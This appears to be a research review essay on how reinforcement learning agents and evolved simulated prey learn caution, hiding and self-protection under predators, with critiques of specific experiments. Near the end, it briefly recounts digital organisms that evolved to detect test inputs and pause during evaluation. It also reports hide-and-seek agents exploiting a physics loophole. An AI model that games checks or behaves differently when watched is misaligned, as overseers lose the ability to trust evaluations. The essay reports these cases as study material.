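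The best threshold for fleeing depends on how common predators are. In one of their examples, 15 per cent of the objects an animal sees are real threats. At the best threshold, the animal flees from 95 per cent of predators and 36 per cent of harmless objects. By their formula, with all other values unchanged, it should flee from 17 per cent of harmless objects when 5 per cent of objects are threats, and from 70 per cent when half are. As the share of threats approaches 100 per cent, the threshold falls without limit and the animal flees from everything, just as the agent trained only in hostile worlds never leaves its shelter.

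Zylberberg and DeWeese also let a simulated population of 2,000 animals evolve. Offspring inherited their parent's threshold with small random changes. In the example with 15 per cent real threats, the average threshold settled at −1.605, close to the calculated best value of −1.645. No animal learned during its life, but the frequency of danger came to shape how all of them responded to an ambiguous sight. An animal in this model would live longest by always fleeing, so the population had not evolved simply to live as long as possible.

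This seems to contradict the risk allocation hypothesis, under which animals should become bolder when danger is common. But Zylberberg and DeWeese's model has no hunger or food reserves, so frequent danger only makes an ambiguous movement more likely to be a predator. The model by Trimmer and colleagues includes reserves, so the need to feed could outweigh that added risk.

Uncertain animals may also benefit from overestimating danger, because an unnecessary flight usually harms them less than an attack. They might then fail to respond to real differences in risk. *Zebra Risk Perception in a Landscape of Fear* reports that zebras' vigilance and flight distance did not vary with how lions used the area. The zebras may not have known which areas were riskier, or they may have had little reason to adjust because nearly all of them live with some risk from lions.

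### The hot stove effect

An agent's training environment limits what it can learn, but so do its own choices, because it finds out how an action turns out only by taking it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this biases learners against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells how the cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

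Suppose that venturing out gives a reward of +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise, while hiding always gives 0. Venturing yields +1 on average, so an agent that knew the odds would always venture. Now suppose a learner tries venturing once and continues until its average reward from venturing falls below zero, after which it always hides. It has a 40 per cent chance of losing on the first try and hiding from then on. Other learners start well but give up after later losses pull their average below zero. About 55 per cent of learners end up hiding permanently.

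The error lasts because an agent learns nothing about the open floor while it hides. An unlucky agent stops going out, so its average stays negative, whereas a lucky one that overestimates venturing keeps going out, and its average gradually falls towards +1.

A learner can develop this bias by sampling less after poor results, even if it never stops completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the true average payoff is 0 and payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected value of its final average is −0.14, and 59 per cent of such learners end with an average below zero. This happens because ten new observations dilute a good start, while only one dilutes a bad start. Most learners underestimate the option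 even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly, though the rest overestimate it by enough to balance the average.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces this kind of failure to partial feedback. If the learner could see from its shelter the reward it would have received each time by venturing out, its estimate of that reward would keep improving while it hid. The learner can also escape if it knows how the options are related. For example, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) notes that a learner that always takes the better-looking of two options will succeed if it knows the sum of their average rewards, since learning one average then reveals the other. Starting with more samples is less reliable. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that such learners can still fail with substantial probability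 after many initial samples of each option.

The settings of the learning algorithm also affect what an agent learns. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated a standard reinforcement learner that chose between a safe payoff of 1 and a risky one that averaged 1.5. The learner tended to end up preferring the safe option if it gave too much weight to recent results or stuck too closely to whichever option looked better. When each result moved its estimate halfway to the latest payoff, rather than a tenth of the way, a much weaker tendency to stick with the better-looking option was enough to produce this preference. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad.

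### Exploration, and what happens when learning stops

The usual reply is that a well-designed agent keeps exploring. If the learner above takes a random action one time in ten, it still ventures out in 5 per cent of steps while it prefers to hide. After a single loss, it needs on average about three more ventures, or about 60 steps, before its estimate stops being negative. Other methods treat uncertain options optimistically, so that after only a few samples the agent doesn't rule out what might be the best one. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) finds that pessimism is a poor way to explore.

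The reply is sound for a single-step choice but weaker in the arena, where occasional random steps almost never lead the agent to the goal and may get it caught.

Studies of people suggest that the effect is real but doesn't always occur. In *The road not taken*, participants who started with a mistaken impression of two options lost most of it once they could sample freely. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that when payoffs kept changing, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk.

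An experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* is closer to the case of a danger that disappears. People adapted more slowly when an option improved than when it got worse. In the second part of the task, those who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44 per cent of the time after an improvement and 67 per cent after a decline. Seeing the results of both options reduced this gap to 12 percentage points, so missing information explains only part of the slower adaptation to improvements.

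All these corrections require the agent to keep learning. Once an engineer freezes the policy, rewards no longer change it. A frozen agent that still takes occasional random steps might cross the empty arena by chance, reach the goal and collect its +1, but it would still hide in the next episode.

A frozen agent with memory can still respond to birdsong, but only if it learned in training what birdsong was useful for. Safe worlds in the training mix don't guarantee this, because the agent may have stopped venturing out before it reached one. If a tenth of the worlds were safe and the agent stopped after venturing out in five, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five were hostile. That agent would have learned nothing from the safe worlds, although a designer looking at the training mix would expect it to come out after hearing two songs.

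## Experiments with a fixed pursuer

Several research groups have built something close to the imagined arena, with a pursuer that follows fixed rules. Most of the agents they trained ran or took direct routes. A few learned to wait or use cover, usually after the researchers changed the rewards or slowed the agent down.

### Mice and agents in matching arenas

*A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) describes a hexagonal arena about 2.3 metres across, with movable obstacles and a robot that fires puffs of air at mice. Thirsty mice have to cross the arena to reach water. The robot moves at about a third of their speed. It drives towards a mouse whenever it has a clear line of sight. Otherwise it picks a random spot outside its view and searches there.

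Han and colleagues recorded eight mice in this kind of arena and trained simulated agents in a digital copy. Their main algorithm, TD-MPC2, learns a model of how the arena changes and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Every quarter of a second, the agent chose a position to move to or stayed still. It always received its own position and distance from the goal, but received the robot's position only while the robot was in view.

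The mice reached the goal without capture in 86 per cent of runs and the agents in about 80 per cent, but their routes differed. The mice visited 77 per cent of the arena, and about 70 per cent of their paths followed the walls, while the agents visited only 21.3 per cent of the arena and never followed the walls. An average run took the mice 14.04 steps and the agents 7.09.

Han and colleagues also measured waiting, defined as moving less than a tenth of the arena's width in the first six steps (1.5 seconds). The mice waited in 27.7 per cent of runs, while the agents did not wait in any of their 1,000 runs. Two other algorithms, DQN and SAC, produced the same direct style after enough training, so the result is not specific to TD-MPC2.

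Lai and colleagues found that, in the arena with obstacles, mice largely kept to two routes along the walls after the robot had gone, but took slower and more varied routes while it was there. Wall-following may therefore have little to do with the robot, although Han and colleagues treat it as a sign of anxiety. Pausing at the entrance is better evidence of caution, because the mice did it more often when the robot was present.

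### Two changes that made the agents cautious

Han and colleagues then tried to make the agents behave more like mice. TD-MPC2 stores past experiences and learns from random samples of them. The first change increased the penalty for each sampled capture from −1 to −200. The agents' paths became more varied and ran along the walls more often, but the agents still did not wait at the entrance.

The second change altered how the algorithm estimates the value of an action, written Q(s, a). This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

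target = r + γ[ Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there. Var is the variance of the estimated values across all available actions, and α sets how heavily the algorithm penalises that variance. Ordinary learning does not include the last term. Han and colleagues estimated the variance from 400 sampled actions and five networks, and set α to 0.1 or 0.2.

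The variance is high when the choice of action matters a lot, such as when the robot is close. If half the available actions are worth 0.8 and the other half −0.8, the variance is 0.64, so with α at 0.2 the target falls by about 0.13. The agent therefore learns to avoid such situations even if it would have chosen a safe action in them.

The two changes reinforce each other. If the bad half of the actions leads to capture, with a reward of −200, the variance rises to about 10,000. Han and colleagues capped the variance at 1,000, but with α at 0.1 this still subtracts 100 from the target, a hundred times the reward for reaching the goal.

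With both changes, the agents waited in 32.4 per cent of runs and took 13.89 steps on average, much like the mice. The overlap between the places the agents and the mice visited rose from 20.9 to 86.1 per cent. This figure doesn't account for how often they visited each place. It also combines runs from two agents, one for each value of α, which would increase the coverage if the two preferred different routes.

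The cautious behaviour appeared only under specific settings, and Han and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept. They also tried penalising every surprising event, but this did not produce waiting. They suggest that this penalty also discourages useful changes, such as moving from danger to safety.

### A language model in the same arena

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4 (GPT-4o, according to their appendix) control the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture and a description of the task, and replied with one move and a one-line explanation. The model set off without waiting, even when it described its plan as moving "cautiously towards the goal". Once it met the robot, it took evasive action. Han and colleagues suggest that language models may lack something like anxiety or fear.

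The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Han and colleagues ran few trials because of the cost, and they give no success rate. They call the prompt neutral, but its sample answer moved towards the goal. The prompt also required a move every time, and it left out both the option of staying still and the size of the penalty for capture. GPT-4o is an old model by now. It had also never trained in this arena, so the experiment can't show what a hostile training environment teaches.

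### A missing instinct or a reasonable risk?

Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning agents lack a self-preservation instinct and readily risk "death" to be slightly more efficient. But the agents may have taken direct routes because these were close to the best policy under the rewards that Han and colleagues set. They made the penalty for capture only as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and justify this by noting that a drink of water and a puff of air are both mild.

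At the task's discount factor of 0.995, seven extra steps reduce the value of the goal by only about 3 per cent. If captures happen about as late in a run as arrivals, the standard agents' policy has a value of about 0.58, and a policy as slow and successful as the mice's would have a value of about 0.67. Waiting would therefore have been worthwhile if it raised the success rate from 80 per cent to just over 81 per cent.

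The alternative explanation therefore holds only if waiting hardly reduced captures in the simulation. Han and colleagues do not report the cautious agents' success rate, which would have shown whether it did. The mice's rate of 86 per cent cannot be used instead, because the mice differed from the agents in many ways besides waiting.

One result suggests that waiting gave little protection. With a capture penalty of 200, avoiding one capture in a hundred runs would improve the average reward per run by about 2, twice the value of the goal. Yet changing the penalty alone did not lead the agents to learn to wait. The entrance may have been a poor refuge, since the robot searches places it can't see. The agents' observations also contained no record of where the robot had last been, so they had less to gain than a mouse from stopping to look. But the algorithm may also have failed to find a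 better policy.

Han and colleagues also trained several algorithms on recordings of the mice. One, IQL, reproduced the waiting. Two others, CQL and COMBO, learned the routes but not the waiting, which Han and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on reward. Simulated agents can therefore learn to wait, but maximising this reward did little to encourage it.

The standard objective has no term for survival, but the mice's fear of the robot was also partly learned. In a pilot test with two mice, Lai and colleagues found that the animals showed little fear while the air puffs were switched off, and sometimes climbed onto the moving robot. The mice learned to avoid the robot after a single puff, while the agents needed several.

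Agents can also learn to protect themselves when the reward depends on it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water in large arenas with predators that chased them on sight. Each episode used a new arena and ended if the agent died. An agent earned 0.5 per step while its health, food, water and energy were all more than half full, and less otherwise.

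These agents were less likely to return to a feeding place where they had met more predators. They typically slept in corners, where they had less contact with predators. Agents that could not injure predators moved in similar ways and survived about as long, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents defended themselves mainly by evading predators rather than fighting them. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. Later they abruptly began to travel further, which they had to do to find enough food.

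The experiment had no matched group without predators, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour the predators caused. But it is a clear counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning agents generally lack self-preservation. Agents learned by reinforcement in both experiments, but their reward depended on staying alive and healthy only in this one.

### Running when fast, hiding when slow

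In an earlier experiment, survival was the entire task. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Hide and Seek*, trained a hider in a simulated room with obstacles. The seeker moved towards the hider if it was visible, and otherwise towards its last seen position. If that failed, the seeker moved through a fixed series of points. In OpenAI's better-known experiments from about the same time, both the hiders and the seekers learned.

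The hider earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 if caught. It had no goal to reach, so it gave up no reward by hiding. Chen and colleagues trained seven variants for eight million steps each, then tested them in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

| Variant | Average steps survived | Full episodes survived | Visibility probe, trained network | Visibility probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
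| Basic | 500 | 45.36% | 75.17% | 64.42% |
| Faster hider | 526 | 34.02% | 77.92% | 60.17% |
| Faster hider with a reward for being out of sight | 406 | 32.99% | 63.17% | 60.00% |
| Seeker that searches at random | 277 | 22.68% | 94.58% | 64.92% |
| Random search and random room layouts | 291 | 17.53% | 95.00% | 71.17% |
| Reward for being out of sight | 236 | 18.56% | 94.92% | 66.17% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 1.03% | 81.08% | 68.92% |

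The basic hider learned to turn away from the seeker and run. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their similar speeds, and in one place they call the speeds the same. But they list speeds of 2 units per second for the hider and 1.5 for the seeker, so the hider could outrun the seeker.

The slower hider moved at 1 unit per second and could not escape that way. Compared with an untrained hider, it spent more time with an obstacle in front of it and neither player in the other's view. This is the closest any of the seven came to hiding by necessity, but it was not very effective. The slower hider lasted 73 steps on average, against 46 for one that acted at random, and it survived to the end of only about 1 in 100 episodes.

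Rewarding concealment directly did not help either. In one variant, the hider earned an extra 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in view. It survived less than half as long as the basic hider, which had no such reward.

The last two columns of the table show whether the hider's network contained information about its own visibility. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the activity of a middle layer whether the seeker could see the hider. With the basic, predictable seeker, the classifier was right 75.17 per cent of the time, about 11 percentage points better than with an untrained network. With a seeker that searched at random, the improvement was about 30 points.

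An agent that trains against one predictable pursuer may therefore learn less about when it is exposed, and it would need that information if the pursuer later behaved differently. But a network can contain this information without using it to choose actions. The hiders that faced the random seeker also survived for less time than the basic hider.

Chen and colleagues conclude instead that a moderate weakness leads an agent to learn richer features, based on a curve fitted to the seven variants. But the slower hider improved on its untrained network by only 12 points, barely more than the basic hider did, so in these data an unpredictable seeker made much more difference than a slow hider. Chen and colleagues also attribute many of the captures to the hider having no memory of the layout or of where it had last seen the seeker.

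### Prey that stood behind barriers

In *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM*, Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022) gave agents a task in which hiding could mean missing rewards. Several simulated prey shared a walled space with barriers and a predator that wandered at random until it saw one of them. The prey earned a reward of 1 for each good point they collected, and lost 0.2 for each bad point and 1 for each capture.

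In recordings, some prey that saw the predator moved to the far side of the nearest barrier and stood with their backs to it. Olmez and colleagues found this behaviour by going through the recordings frame by frame, but did not count how often it happened. Their clearest example comes from prey that had trained for 580,000 steps. Prey that trained for a million steps were caught more often, 73 times on average instead of 55, but their score rose from 207 to 565 because they collected far more good points. Without a count, we can't tell whether they also hid less.

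Olmez and colleagues also trained prey without the predator, then tested them with and without it. The table shows averages over 50 test runs with prey trained for a million steps.

| Predator in training | Predator in test | Good points | Bad points | Captures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,455 | 491 | 0 | 1,357 |
| No | Yes | 1,477 | 505 | 102 | 1,274 |
| Yes | Yes | 779 | 707 | 73 | 565 |
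| Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Prey trained without the predator scored more than twice as high as prey trained with it. The prey trained with the predator were captured about 29 fewer times, which saved them 29 points, but they collected about 700 fewer good points. As in the break-even model, boldness was the better policy because the penalty for a capture was no larger than the reward for one success.

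The prey that trained with the predator could therefore have learned a better policy, but they did not find it in a million steps of training. They may have become too cautious, but the predator may also have disrupted their learning more generally. They collected about 200 more bad points than the prey that trained alone, which caution does not explain. They were also captured more often per good point collected (0.09 captures against 0.07).

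### After the pursuer has gone

Lai and colleagues removed the pursuer for mice, but none of these experiments removed it for a trained agent. Once the mice's behaviour around the robot had settled, the researchers tested them for five more days without it. Crossings rose from 26.8 to 57.3 per half-hour session, and the average route shortened from 418 to 340 centimetres. Pauses near the entrance fell from 2.8 to 1.2 per crossing. The mice still sometimes peeked around obstacles.

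The mice had two advantages over an agent that had trained only in danger and was no longer learning. They were still learning during those five days. Before the robot first appeared, they had also learned to cross the arena, so they had a safe routine to return to.

The missing test, running the trained agents without a pursuer, would be easy to do but more informative in some simulated arenas than in others. Han and colleagues' cautious agents still went to the goal. If they took just as long in an empty arena, their regret would be only about 0.03 compared with the standard agents' direct routes. Chen and colleagues' hider would earn the full reward whatever it did, because every step without a seeker counts as survival.

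The prey trained by Olmez and colleagues would be the most informative to test without a predator, because hiding behind a barrier takes time they could spend collecting points. The researchers already had the trained prey, a version of the space without a predator, and a benchmark score of 1,357 from prey that never met a predator. A much lower score would show that the effects of hostile training had outlasted the threat. Counting the time the prey spent behind barriers would show whether hiding was the reason.

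## Experiments in which the adversaries also learn or evolve

An agent can keep using whatever works against a pursuer with fixed rules. If the pursuer also learns, it may start to search any hiding place that the agent uses often. The training distribution then changes during training, even if the layout and rewards stay the same.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the board game Go. A lone player who wants to surround as much of the board as possible can place stones along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, the game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence of challenges that learners create for each other an autocurriculum. No designer has to choose the next environment, unlike in methods that select environments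 by the agent's regret.

A learning opponent can also counteract the hot stove effect, because a pursuer that learns to raid the shelter forces a hiding agent to try something else. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. The agent always takes the action that looks best, and it reaches new situations because the value of that action keeps changing. This works only while the opponent can still improve. If the pursuer can never enter the shelter, its learning gives the agent no reason to leave.

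Changes in the agent's and adversaries' strategies don't always lead to anything new. Suppose the arena has two shelters and the pursuer has time to search only one. The agent hides in the north shelter until the pursuer learns to look there, then in the south shelter until the pursuer learns that, then in the north again. Leibo and colleagues compare such cycles to rock-paper-scissors and warn that agents can fall into them by forgetting how to beat old strategies. Designers therefore usually train agents against many earlier versions of their opponents as well as the latest one.

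*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and revised the programs. When each new program had to compete with the winners of up to ten earlier rounds, instead of only the latest winner, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 per cent. Programs developed against a single fixed opponent did well against a much narrower range of opponents. Together they beat or tied with 96 per cent of 294 programs written by people, but the average program beat or tied with only 28 per cent.

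### Hide-and-seek with learning seekers

In the best-known experiment with learning opponents, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. All the agents learned by self-play and shared one network.

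At each step, the hiders received +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 if the seekers could see at least one. The seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, to make forts |
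| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the space and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes they don't need before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to find a new one. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The seekers could ride boxes only because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground.

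The forts show that agents can learn elaborate ways to hide, but they aren't evidence that danger leads agents to hide, because the hiders were rewarded for staying unseen and gave up nothing by sitting in a fort. A hider that stayed out of sight for all 144 counted steps earned 144, the maximum reward. The same problem affects Visual Hide and Seek, where the hider's only goal was survival.

Even with this reward, the hiders first learned to flee. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), early versions of the space had no boundary, so the hiders ran away forever and always won. In the published version, where the hiders learned to build forts, the designers had made agents lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

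The number of stages the agents reached also depended on the training method. When Baker and colleagues updated the network from batches of experience an eighth or a quarter of the usual large size, the agents never reached the fourth stage. They also failed to reach it in the allotted time when the part of the system that estimates future rewards could see only what the agent saw. So when an agent never gets past a simple strategy, the cause may be its training method rather than a weak opponent.

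Fort building did not transfer well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks. One was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned this slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and both ended with the same reward. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, concluded that the agents could build shelters in the game but could not use the skill elsewhere without a lot more training. The researchers had reset the last layer of each network before the new tasks, so the test does not show how the original trained policy would have behaved in them.

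Newer systems reach some of the same strategies far sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model. They saw the space through generated images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, they wrote down lessons for the next round. The hiders built shelters within 20 games, and the seekers used ramps within 50. *AgentGarten* warns against comparing these figures directly with those from 2019, because the pretrained agents already knew about objects and tools. The model also knew what a shelter was before the first game, so we can learn little from this result about what hostile experience teaches.

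### How much the variety of environments mattered

Baker and colleagues varied the walls, boxes, team sizes and starting positions from episode to episode. They then removed some of this variation to see how many stages the agents would still reach. The main results were:

| Agents per team | Number of boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
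| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the two rows marked "with movable shields", the hiders ran away and held boxes between themselves and the seekers instead of building forts. Baker and colleagues suggest that variety helps agents discover how to use tools, even though it also gives them more situations to master.

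The table supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. The number of stages fell only when the researchers removed the walls or, once the walls were gone, reduced each team to one agent. Both changes did more than reduce variety. Without walls, the hiders had less cover and less to build against, and a lone hider had nobody to help it build. Baker and colleagues found that teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider. When the researchers reduced variety without these side effects, by fixing the boxes or the starting positions, the number of stages stayed the same.

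No row has walls in fixed positions, so the results don't separate the two explanations. The closest case is a simpler environment with a single room in one corner, where the interior walls stayed in place and only the doors moved. Agents there still reached four stages, and the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with boxes. So having walls seems to have mattered even when they hardly varied.

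The setup in the last row holds constant everything the table lists, but it is still not a singleton environment for the hider. The seeker's policy kept changing, so the hider met different situations late in training than early on.

### When the hiders had something else to gain

Baker and colleagues also tested hiders that could earn rewards by eating. In the first version, five food pellets lay in the middle of the space. Each pellet gave the hiders +1 per step when a hider was close enough to eat it and the whole team was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food.

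In the second version, food disappeared when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders with eight long boxes faced two seekers, and the hiders had to enclose the whole square to get the most food. They learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the playing area's, and after about 45 billion when the sides were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

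Of the hide-and-seek experiments, this one came closest to hiding in the sense used here, because the hiders passed up food while staying unseen. But the small fort may not have been their best option. The larger square had 56 per cent more area than the one they enclosed, and Baker and colleagues do not say whether eight boxes were enough to surround it. If eight boxes were enough, the hiders had settled for a safe policy before finding a better one. Otherwise, ignoring the food may have been sensible, since food in the open was worth nothing to a team that a seeker could see.

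A third version removed the reward for staying unseen. Seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and trapped them behind boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then brought a box to close the trap.

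The seekers couldn't move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, so the hiders did not need to hide and could attack at no risk. This version is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when an attack is dangerous. The way the hiders built the trap also depended on small penalties. They normally lost a point if they went too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, they learned to build the trap in half the time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers.

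Evolution has also produced a kind of hiding that nobody rewarded directly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise them, stop copying during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance.

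### Fear as an evolved reward

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let rewards evolve, whereas the designers of hide-and-seek chose them. The simulated prey and predators lived in a walled square and used energy to move. They could starve, and their risk of dying also rose with age. Prey ate food that appeared at random places, and predators ate prey. Animals with enough energy could reproduce.

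Each newborn started with a random network and learned how to behave by reinforcement learning. It inherited only four numbers from its parent, with small random changes. For prey, they determined the reward at each step:

reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 w₂ × effort + 0.1 w₃ × nearness of the closest prey + 0.1 w₄ × nearness of the closest predator

Nearness runs from 0, when the animal senses nothing, to 1 at contact. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w₄ "fear". If w₄ is −20, the prey loses 1 point per step when a predator is at a nearness of 0.5, and it learns to avoid such encounters. Prey can't learn from their own deaths, but with an inherited fear they can learn to avoid predators while they are still alive. A positive w₃ rewards prey for staying near each other.

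Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with the same settings but different random seeds. In three runs, most prey evolved fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight for predators and a strong attraction to other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these prey well enough to replace individual avoidance.

Both types could exist in the same world. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through the 10.24 million steps. One formed larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The fearful lineage became the more numerous one between 8 and 9 million steps. The other runs also contained prey with both positive and negative weights for predators, so the runs differed mainly in which type was more common. A longer simulation might have ended with a different majority, or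 with only one type.

The runs began with the same environment, but the predators evolved too, so the prey in different runs did not face the same threat by the end. In most runs, predators evolved a reward for being near prey. In the two runs where prey were attracted to predators, this reward stayed close to zero, perhaps because the prey came to them.

Changing the predators' hunting ability had a clearer effect. Predators with larger mouths could catch prey from a wider range of angles, and prey facing them evolved stronger fear and a stronger attraction to each other. The average number of prey fell from 398 with small-mouthed predators to 331 with large-mouthed ones.

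More food had the opposite effect on fear. When food appeared 20 per cent faster than usual, most prey had a positive weight for predators, even though the average number of predators rose from 23 to 25. This resembles the risk allocation hypothesis's prediction that frequent danger can make animals less cautious, but the food supply changed along with the danger. Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a population died out, so these results come from only 5 of the 13 runs with extra food.

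They then replaced the predators with stationary pits that took 10 units of energy from an animal each time it fell in. In all five reported runs, the animals evolved an attraction to pits. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the food that had gathered around the pits made them worth approaching despite the danger. Many animals died close to the pits, but some survived three or four falls.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was probably important for the evolution of fear. The comparison can't establish this, because the pits differed from the predators in other ways besides not moving. A fall was often survivable, the number of pits never changed, and food collected around them. A stationary pit that always killed, in a world with evenly spread food, would be a fairer test of whether movement matters. But the experiment shows that regular harm alone doesn't produce avoidance when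 the reward for approaching is high enough.

Kanagawa and Doya did not measure hiding, and the world had no obstacles to hide behind. They mention that inactive groups tended to gather along the outer walls. When measuring group size, they excluded all animals within 60 units of the walls, a strip that made up 23 per cent of the area. The inactive animals may have been avoiding predators, or they may have got stuck.

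Other simulations have produced grouping without rewarding it. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) trained both predators and prey by reinforcement learning. When a predator caught a prey, the predator received +1 and the prey −1. The prey learned to flock and to swirl. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012), prey evolved to swarm when swarming confused the predators. Swarming did not help against predators with a field of view of 60 degrees or less, so the best defence depended on how much the predator could see.

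### Several stable answers to one threat

A simpler experiment shows how identical agents can learn to behave differently. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid on paths that intersected or ran head-on. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for a collision. The agent that first discovered the reward learned to go straight across, and the other adapted by learning to step aside or wait.

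Suppose an agent earns 1 for crossing directly without a collision, 0.8 for making way, and −1 for a collision. If the other agent goes straight with probability p, an agent that goes straight earns 1 − 2p on average, which is more than the 0.8 for making way only if p is below 0.1. Once one agent goes straight more than a tenth of the time, the other does better to make way, which makes going straight safer for the first. A small early difference can grow until each agent has a fixed role. Neither can then gain by changing its behaviour alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

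Evolution can also produce different strategies against a predator that never changes. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, Van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) evolved groups of 100 simulated prey against predators that each used one of four fixed ways of choosing a target. The prey's movements combined six tendencies, such as staying near neighbours and turning away from a predator, and evolution adjusted the weight of each. For each kind of predator, five trials reached similar survival rates but often settled on different weights. Some of the weights may have had little effect on survival, in which case their differences between trials were only chance.

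The most striking strategy was to ignore the predator. When the predator always attacked the nearest prey, the best prey in three of the five trials flew straight ahead in their starting formation, and up to about 60 per cent survived. The predator was faster than the prey and could eat several at once if they bunched together, so staying evenly spaced limited the losses. This strategy relied on the training environment, where every simulation began with the prey in the same evenly spaced positions. It might fail if the prey started out bunched together.

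Facing many opponents may narrow the range of strategies that emerge. Kumar and colleagues ran their program contest 96 times from different starting programs. As each new program had to compete with a larger number of earlier winners, programs from separate runs came to perform more alike against human-written opponents, although their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs.

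Most of the other experiments had too few runs to detect such a trend or to show how common each answer is. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the same algorithm in the same game can produce vastly different strategies from different random seeds. Baker and colleagues based their main sequence of stages on three runs. If a third of runs normally developed differently, a set of three would include none of those about 30 per cent of the time. Kanagawa and Doya's two runs out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not say how often they repeated their training.

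These experiments show that one set of starting conditions can lead to more than one lasting response. They don't show how often hiding would be one of those responses. The main hide-and-seek game rewarded hiders for staying unseen, and the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's world had nowhere to hide. A better test would give the agents cover, a goal other than hiding and a penalty for capture, then let the pursuers learn over dozens of runs.

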